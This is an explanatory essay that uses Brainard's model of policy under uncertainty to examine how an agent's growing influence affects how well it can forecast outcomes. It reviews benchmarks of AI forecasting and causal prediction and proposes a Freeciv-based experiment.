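Someone who can predict who will win a chess game may still have little idea how long it will last or which pieces will be left at the end. This hardly matters in chess, but elsewhere people may care a great deal about how an agent reaches its goal. Suppose a city government has enough power to keep the average commute below 30 minutes. Residents could predict their journey times without knowing whether the government will dig tunnels, charge drivers or demolish a neighbourhood to build a road. Rents and air quality will depend on the method it picks. The government may not know which method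 it will pick either, because the best one could depend on costs or inventions it hasn't learned about yet.

In the table, the plan that makes the outcome most predictable makes the side effect least predictable. A single action can't control both, because it can't offset two independent disturbances. The economist Jan Tinbergen argued that a government generally needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has targets. If the city could also control how many homes are built, it might keep both journey times and rents close to what it wants. Air quality would still depend on which roads it decided to build.

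## What happens when influence and foresight grow together

A city government that wants shorter journeys has to predict how much a new road will help. If it overestimates the benefit by 10%, the mistake hardly matters for one junction but could matter a great deal for a ring road. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, analysed this kind of problem for economic policy. The simplest version of his model is

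outcome = P × a + u

Here a is the size of the action, P is how far the outcome moves for each unit of action, and u is everything else that affects the outcome. Let σ_P be the typical error in the agent's estimate of P, and σ_u the typical size of what it can't foresee in u. If the two are unrelated, then

forecast variance = a² × σ_P² + σ_u²

The size of the agent's action multiplies the agent's response uncertainty, σ_P, so an agent that does nothing faces only the noise, σ_u.

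### Brainard's case for caution

Suppose the agent wants the outcome to equal T, and its best estimate of P is P̄. Its average squared miss is

(P̄ × a − T)² + a² × σ_P² + σ_u²

This is smallest when

a = (T / P̄) × P̄² / (P̄² + σ_P²)

T/P̄ is what the agent would do if it were sure of P. The fraction after it is below 1 whenever the agent is unsure of P, so the agent should do less. If T is 10, P̄ is 1 and σ_P is 0.5, the best action is 8. Acting at 10 would add 25 to the average squared miss. Acting at 8 adds 20, of which 4 comes from an expected shortfall of 2 and 16 from the uncertainty about P. The noise σ_u doesn't appear in the formula for a, so noise alone is no reason to do less. SUERF (2022) gives the same formula for a central bank that is unsure how strongly interest rates affect inflation. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the advice to do less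 under this kind of uncertainty the Brainard conservatism principle.

Economists have since found cases where such caution is a mistake. One is when a central bank doesn't know how much of this year's inflation will carry over into next year. Suppose inflation is 4 points above target, and between 50% and 90% of that gap will carry over. If the bank does nothing, next year's gap will be between 2 and 3.6 points. If it first cuts the gap to 1 point, next year's will be between 0.5 and 0.9. Because strong action narrows the range of possible outcomes, the bank may do best to respond more aggressively than if it were certain, as *Monetary policy with uncertain parameters* shows. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this result to Craine's 1979 work.

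Caution can also fail because people expect it. Suppose a shock will push inflation 4 points above target, and P̄ and σ_P are again 1 and 0.5. Under Brainard's rule, the bank offsets 80% of the shock and leaves inflation 0.8 points too high. But if people foresee this and raise their own prices to match, the push grows to 4.8 points. The bank offsets 80% of that, people adjust again, and so on until the push reaches 5 points. The bank then offsets 4 points, as much as a bank that ignored the uncertainty, but inflation is still 1 point too high. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023) call this a pitfall in applying Brainard's principle to central banks. Their summary for the Banque de France adds that a bank can act cautiously at first if people take time to learn about the shock, but must eventually respond in full.

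The variance formula also assumes that P and u are uncorrelated, an assumption that *Macroprudential policy under uncertainty* (2016) describes as standard. If an action tends to raise the outcome most when other events are lowering it, acting can reduce the spread of outcomes. With σ_P at 0.2, σ_u at 1 and a correlation of −0.5 between P and u, an action of size 1 lowers the forecast variance from 1 to 0.84.

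### Tested and untested scale

We can use Brainard's formula to work out what happens as an agent grows, once we specify how the agent learned P. The arithmetic in this section extends his model and does not come from any published study.

Suppose the agent has taken 25 actions of size 1, and σ_u is 1. If the timing of its actions, unlike the thermostat's, didn't depend on other events, its estimate of P has a typical error of 1/√25, or 0.2. The table gives the typical error of its next forecast.

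| Situation | σ_P | σ_u | Next action | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 past actions of size 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| The same record, larger action | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 2.24 |
| Both uncertainties halved | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.12 |
| σ_P cut tenfold, σ_u halved | 0.02 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.54 |
| 25 past actions of size 10 | 0.02 | 1 | 10 | 1.02 |

Taking an action ten times larger than any before it more than doubles the agent's error. Even if the agent also becomes twice as good at foreseeing both P and u, its error is slightly larger than before its actions grew. Cutting σ_P tenfold reduces the error much more, but with σ_u at 0.5 that would take 625 actions of size 1. The agent can learn just as much about P from 25 past actions of size 10, with no improvement in foresight, because the effect of a large action stands out more clearly from the noise.

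In general, after n past actions of size s,

forecast error = σ_u × √(1 + (a/s)² / n)

The error depends only on the ratio a/s, so a company that has always been huge can forecast as well as one that has always been small. The error rises when the agent goes beyond the scale it has tested.

The larger error may still be small relative to the effect. If P is about 1, an action of size 10 moves the outcome by about 10, and an error of 2.24 is 22% of that. For an action of size 1, the error is larger than the effect. The bigger agent can therefore be much surer that its action will work, even though it predicts the final outcome less precisely.

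An agent's forecast error rises less when its actions grow gradually than when they jump suddenly. If each action is g times as large as the last, and the agent updates its estimate of P every time, its forecast error settles at g × σ_u. That is 1.1 times the noise if its actions grow by 10% a round, and twice the noise if they double. If they double while better foresight cuts σ_u by 10% a round, the error is about 2.2 times the current noise, but it also falls by 10% a round. So in this model, steadily improving foresight eventually outweighs steadily growing influence. But if the agent's actions suddenly become 100 times larger after 25 small ones, it would need to become about 20 times better at foreseeing both P and u to keep its error from rising.

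Forecasters disagree about how far σ_u can fall. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study, coauthored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets' errors were only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports and 6% smaller for box-office revenue. Reeves argues that much of the remaining variation may be impossible to predict. The essay replies that sports leagues match teams evenly to keep results uncertain, and gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will far surpass the best humans.

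### What the model leaves out

Brainard's equation makes the effect proportional to the action. Suppose the true effect of an action of size a is instead a + 0.05 × a². At size 1 the extra term is 0.05, which is too small to notice. At size 10 it is 5, so an agent that has only taken actions of size 1 expects an effect of about 10.5 and gets 15. That miss is twice the typical error the formula gave. More actions of size 1 would never reveal the problem, because they would only measure the effect at size 1 more precisely. A non-linear response can also make the effects of large actions easier to predict, if the effect levels off. For example, once an app has sent every driver away from a road, stronger advice has no further effect on traffic there.

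More capable forecasters can do worse when a trend breaks. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models the first 60 steps of 50 simulated epidemics as unlabelled numbers and asked for ranges of likely values up to 210 steps ahead. Cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability rank and accuracy rank, because they recognised the exponential growth and extended it further. When cases grew linearly before a similar drop, more capable models made better forecasts (+0.61).

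Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in American measles records from 1928 to 1962, where more capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones twenty weeks ahead. Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the problem for Covid-19 but not for hyperinflation. They ran these tests with the models' reasoning set to a minimum, and the models did not affect the data. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a growing agent, though such an agent must also extend patterns beyond the range where it learned them.

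When people adapt to an agent, old records can become misleading even if the agent acts at a familiar scale, unless its actions are small enough not to change people's beliefs. Adaptation raises the agent's prediction error when rivals study it, as happens with large funds, but can lower the error when people coordinate with the agent or learn its rules.

Some actions are also irreversible. A central bank can change its interest rate 25 times, but a government can dam a particular river only once. If its experience with other rivers doesn't apply, it has to rely on theory, so σ_P may be large when it decides. Once the dam is built, some things become easier to forecast. For example, forecasters no longer have to predict yearly floods in the valley that is now a reservoir.

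### What tests of AI forecasters measure

AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting events that they don't influence. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests probability forecasts of real events, with questions drawn from prediction markets and from data series such as share prices. In the spring of 2026, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) still led the best language models by 0.017 in average squared error, or about a year of progress. By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

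The comparison has weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market prices they were given. An AI system could therefore do well on the market questions largely by copying the price.

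Results on the forecasting site Metaculus point the same way. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the site's professional forecasters outscored the bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and Metaculus (2026) still put them ahead in February 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth. In August, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing companies, had cautioned that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

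One question in the cup was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. A bot's answer has almost no effect on whether one does. In Brainard's terms, these contests measure how small a forecaster can make σ_u, and a bot can win them without knowing how the world would respond to its actions. The influence of AI forecasts may slowly grow. Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that they probably already have a small effect on markets, because some customers use them when trading.

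Evidence about how well AI systems predict responses is less encouraging. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on questions like "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them. That test was about a year old, and the systems have improved since. Questions about what an action would cause are even harder to score, because we never see what would have happened without it.

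Researchers can avoid this problem by using a computer game. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations trade, build cities and fight. The researchers copy a saved game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and let the computer play on. They can then score a forecast of what happens in the altered world.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, used this approach to test eleven language models on eleven kinds of change. They scored the predicted effects with

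capture = 1 − (total error in predicted effects) / (total size of actual effects)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. Because the game involves chance, even a forecaster with full knowledge of the game could score only about 0.39. In the main setting, every model scored below zero, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b. Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but they often exaggerated the size. Depending on the model, 17% to 35% of predictions with the right direction were more than twice the actual effect.

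Skill at ordinary forecasting didn't reliably make a model good at predicting effects. GLM-5.3 forecast quantities in unaltered games better than any other model, but was below average at predicting the direction of effects. Knowledge of the game helped far more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own, but 0.13 when Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual containing the game's rules and patterns from 447 other games. This suggests that σ_P was the models' main weakness, and that an agent can reduce σ_P by learning how its particular world works.

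### A direct test

The models in these experiments only observed changes that the researchers made. A test of whether influence makes forecasting harder would need a model to govern one of the civilizations and forecast the results of its own decisions. Before each major decision, the model would privately give ranges for quantities such as the size of its rivals' territory and armies 50 turns later. Merrill and colleagues found that yes-or-no scoring hid the errors of the more capable models, so ranges are better here than yes-or-no questions.

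The experimenters would vary influence by giving the civilization a twentieth, a fifth or half of the world's cities. To check how much influence the cities gave it, they could replay the same saved game with a default decision in place of the civilization's own and measure how much the outcomes changed. They would vary skill by using weaker and stronger models, or by giving only some of the models the manual. They would test every level of influence with every level of skill. Outside the laboratory, influence and skill are hard to separate because large organisations can usually afford better forecasters.

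Each model would also need practice games. Half the models would practise with a civilization as large as the one they would later govern, and half with a much smaller one. In some games the rivals would follow fixed scripts, as they do in ForecastBench-Sim. In others they would be language models that could study the governing model's past decisions and change their strategies.

The experimenters replayed each decision many times with different random events to measure how much the outcomes vary even for someone who knows the game perfectly. They could then tell whether a large error came from a more erratic world or from a poor forecast.

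If error rises with influence only for models that practised at a small size, the likely cause is untested scale, as in the extended version of Brainard's model. If it also rises for models that practised at full size, but only against rivals that adapt, the cause is probably the rivals' responses. If it rises even with full-size practice and scripted rivals, influence is making the game harder to predict through something Brainard's equation leaves out, such as non-linear effects. The test would still not cover surprises from new knowledge, because players in Freeciv can't invent anything its programmers didn't include.
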